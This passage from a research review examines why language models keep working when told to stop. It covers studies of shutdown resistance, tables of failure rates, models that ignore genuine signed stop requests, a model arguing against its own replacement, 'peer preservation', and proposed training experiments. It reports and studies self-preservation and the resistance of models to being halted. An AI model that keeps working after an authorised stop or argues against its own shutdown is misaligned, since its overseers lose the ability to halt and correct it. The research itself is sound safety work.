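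The 7 percent isn't comparable with Palisade's rates, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure. Some of those failures were misunderstandings in which the model took no action as a way of accepting the shutdown. The clarified instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, as did moving the shutdown to the end of the task.

When Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning was about completing the task or saving its progress. In a third of the non-compliant runs of the original test, the reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. They add that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible, but this test has too many confounders to measure it.

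Their result doesn't show that ambiguous instructions were the whole cause, because a clear instruction may also outweigh a remaining reason to keep running. One commenter on the post objected that the models might identify avoiding shutdown as useful for their task but give priority to explicit instructions. A reply distinguished between a narrow tendency to avoid a shutdown that would prevent a particular assigned task and a general tendency towards self-preservation produced by reinforcement learning. The narrow tendency is enough to explain the results.

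The version in which the model learns it will be wiped has a similar limitation. It included the clarified instructions, which had already brought compliance to 100 percent. The result shows that the threat of deletion didn't override a clear instruction, but it doesn't show whether the threat would have mattered when the instructions conflicted.

### Newer models on ordinary work

A newer study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), tests models on ordinary programming work. The researchers cut off recorded sessions in which an agent was fixing software or working at a command line, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what a model did next. The model could check a digital signature to verify that the request came from its authorised operator. Seven models each faced 50 tasks from each of three collections: the benchmarks SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and SWE-chat, which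 contains recorded conversations with real developers. Each task was run with six wordings of the request at ten points in the session, for a total of 63,000 tests. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each model failed to comply.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench without the signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
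| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

Most of these rates are low, although the models were in the middle of a task, as in Palisade's test. The two studies measure different things, so the lower rates don't prove that newer models resist less. The final column comes from a smaller experiment in which the models could not verify the request. In most of the additional failures there, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

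Some of this may be sensible caution. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the models read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 such requests, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. A model that often ignores unverified requests may be guarding against tampering, but on SWE-chat, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine.

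The models' stated reasons were mostly about the request or the work. On Terminal-Bench, 39 percent of the failures came with a statement that the request looked suspicious, 22 percent with a statement that the task came first, and 5 percent with a claim to be nearly finished. About a quarter came with no reason. The published breakdown has no category for self-preservation, so any appeals to it would be among the other reasons, which account for 9 percent. A separate model assigned these labels, and Biyani and colleagues caution that the labels don't establish what caused the behaviour.

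Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties. This is an overall judgement about the model, so it does little to explain why some models keep working after being asked to stop.

### Four explanations

At least four things could make a language model keep going when someone tells it to stop. It might have carried over a survival incentive from training. It might be trying to finish its task. Its instructions might conflict, leaving it unsure what its user wants. Or it might be imitating human writing, in which people and fictional machines often don't want to die. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause. The predictions for the survival incentive assume that training rewarded the model for every step.

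| Explanation | The stop comes after the work is done | The notice says the model will be wiped | The notice says the task is cancelled | Training reversed the sign of the step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival incentive | still resists | no change | no change | seeks the stop |
| Pressure to finish | complies | no change | complies | no change |
| Unclear instructions | complies | no change | complies if this settles the conflict | no change |
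| Imitation of human text | may resist | resists more | little change | no change |

In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test, the model always complied after submission. This is evidence against a survival incentive from step rewards and, somewhat less strongly, against imitation. It is consistent with both pressure to finish and unclear instructions. These two explanations are hard to separate because conflicting instructions matter only if the model has some reason to continue, and the task provides one.

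Biyani and colleagues' cancellation notice states that the requesting team has cancelled the task and won't use the changes, but it doesn't instruct the model to stop. It had the lowest failure rate in each of the three collections. On SWE-chat, the rate was 0.3 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task." If unclear instructions were the main problem, the explicit order should have worked better. The results suggest that models stop more readily when finishing no longer serves a purpose. The pattern didn't hold in the smaller experiment without signatures, where an emergency halt from a human overseer had the lowest failure rate.

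Failures in that smaller experiment were most common, at 21 percent on SWE-bench and 31 percent on Terminal-Bench, when the model was warned that it had used 95 percent of its token budget and then ordered to stop. In one response to this warning, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The model treated the order as a deadline, as we would expect if it were under pressure to finish.

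The evidence from the timing of the request is less consistent. If a tendency to finish tasks causes resistance, models should resist more when they are nearly done. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3 percent near the start of the recordings to 1.2 percent near the end. But on Terminal-Bench they peaked in the middle and then fell, and on SWE-chat they stayed roughly level.

There is some direct evidence that imitation alone can produce self-preserving talk. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained a model to copy single answers in which an assistant treats its continued operation as worth preserving, with no reward for longer episodes. In longer conversations, the trained model argued against its own replacement, citing losses such as unfinished work. A judge model scored one example 8 out of 10 for self-preserving advocacy, though the trained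 model neither refused nor deceived anyone.

Imitation might also explain why models sometimes act to protect other models, since they may have learned from human data to protect others. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study of this behavior, called "peer preservation". A survival incentive wouldn't predict it, since keeping another model running doesn't make a model's own episode longer.

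*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models stated a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. If the episode is a single answer, saying "I would rather not be shut down" doesn't prolong it. It is more likely that the judgements favoured answers with this kind of content. The 2026 paper also notes that choosing to keep running in its own test doesn't show that a model has a self-preservation objective.

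Pressure to finish the task currently explains the most about resistance to shutdown, and unclear instructions make the resistance worse. The evidence against other explanations is weaker than it looks because the tests weren't designed to detect them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two earlier studies of self-preservation and concluded that the evidence doesn't yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario's design. Biyani and colleagues point out that their test covers only goals given in the conversation. A model would acquire a survival incentive in training, so a test for one should vary the training.

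### Tests that would separate them

The most direct test would be to train matched agents that differ only in their incentive to survive, then give them all the same new stop signal. The agents need to behave alike in training. Changing the sign of the reward in the pole task wouldn't work, because one agent would learn to balance the pole and the other to drop it.

The earlier example of an agent that can walk to a goal, crash or wander makes this possible. Walking to the goal is the best policy with a step reward of either +0.03 or −0.2, but it returns about 4.5 in the first case and about −1.5 in the second. A researcher could train one group of agents on each reward, check that both groups walk to the goal, and then add a switch near the start that ends the episode with a reward of zero. To maximize the training reward, the first group should avoid the switch and the second should use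 it. If both groups avoid it, they have probably learned to head for the goal regardless of the per-step incentive. If both treat it like any other tile, nothing relevant from training has carried over to the switch.

An agent can respond to what the switch does only if it can predict the switch's effect. If the agent plans with a learned model of its environment, the researcher could keep its goals fixed and let it learn what the switch does by exploring without reward. A policy without such a model would have to be tested the first time it encounters a switch, using some switches that resemble the crash and some that don't, because if it learned from runs that the switch cut short, any avoidance could come from this new training.

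Another version of the experiment would vary how the learning rule treats the end of an episode. Two groups of agents would face the same externally imposed stops during training. For one group, the learning rule would count zero reward after each stop, and for the other it would bootstrap past the stop. Only the first group would have an incentive to avoid the stops. If that incentive carries over, only that group should avoid a later stop signal that looks different.

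The same idea works for language models. A researcher could take two copies of one model, train both to fix bugs, and stop some runs at random. A stopped run would score zero for one copy and its predicted chance of success for the other. The researcher would then send both copies a shutdown notice in wording that never appeared in training. The notice could arrive during a task, after submission or after a cancellation. If only unclear instructions or imitation shaped their responses, the copies would respond alike, since both have the same instructions and learned from the same text. A difference between them would have to come from how training scored the stopped runs.

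There seems to be no published experiment that trains matched agents like this and then introduces a new stop signal, though some studies have used parts of the design. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) trained three models from the same starting point with different reward models, partly to reduce stated survival instincts. This varied which answers earned a reward but not how the learning rule treated endings. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for self-preservation without changing the training. It asks a model to decide whether one system should replace another, then swaps the model's role and checks whether its decision stays consistent. A model that favours whichever system it is playing shows a bias that conflicting instructions can't easily explain.

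The closest existing evidence comes from the DReST training described earlier, whose effect carried over to unfamiliar shutdown choices. But that training was designed to remove a preference between run lengths, so it does not show whether an ordinary, accidental survival incentive would also carry over.
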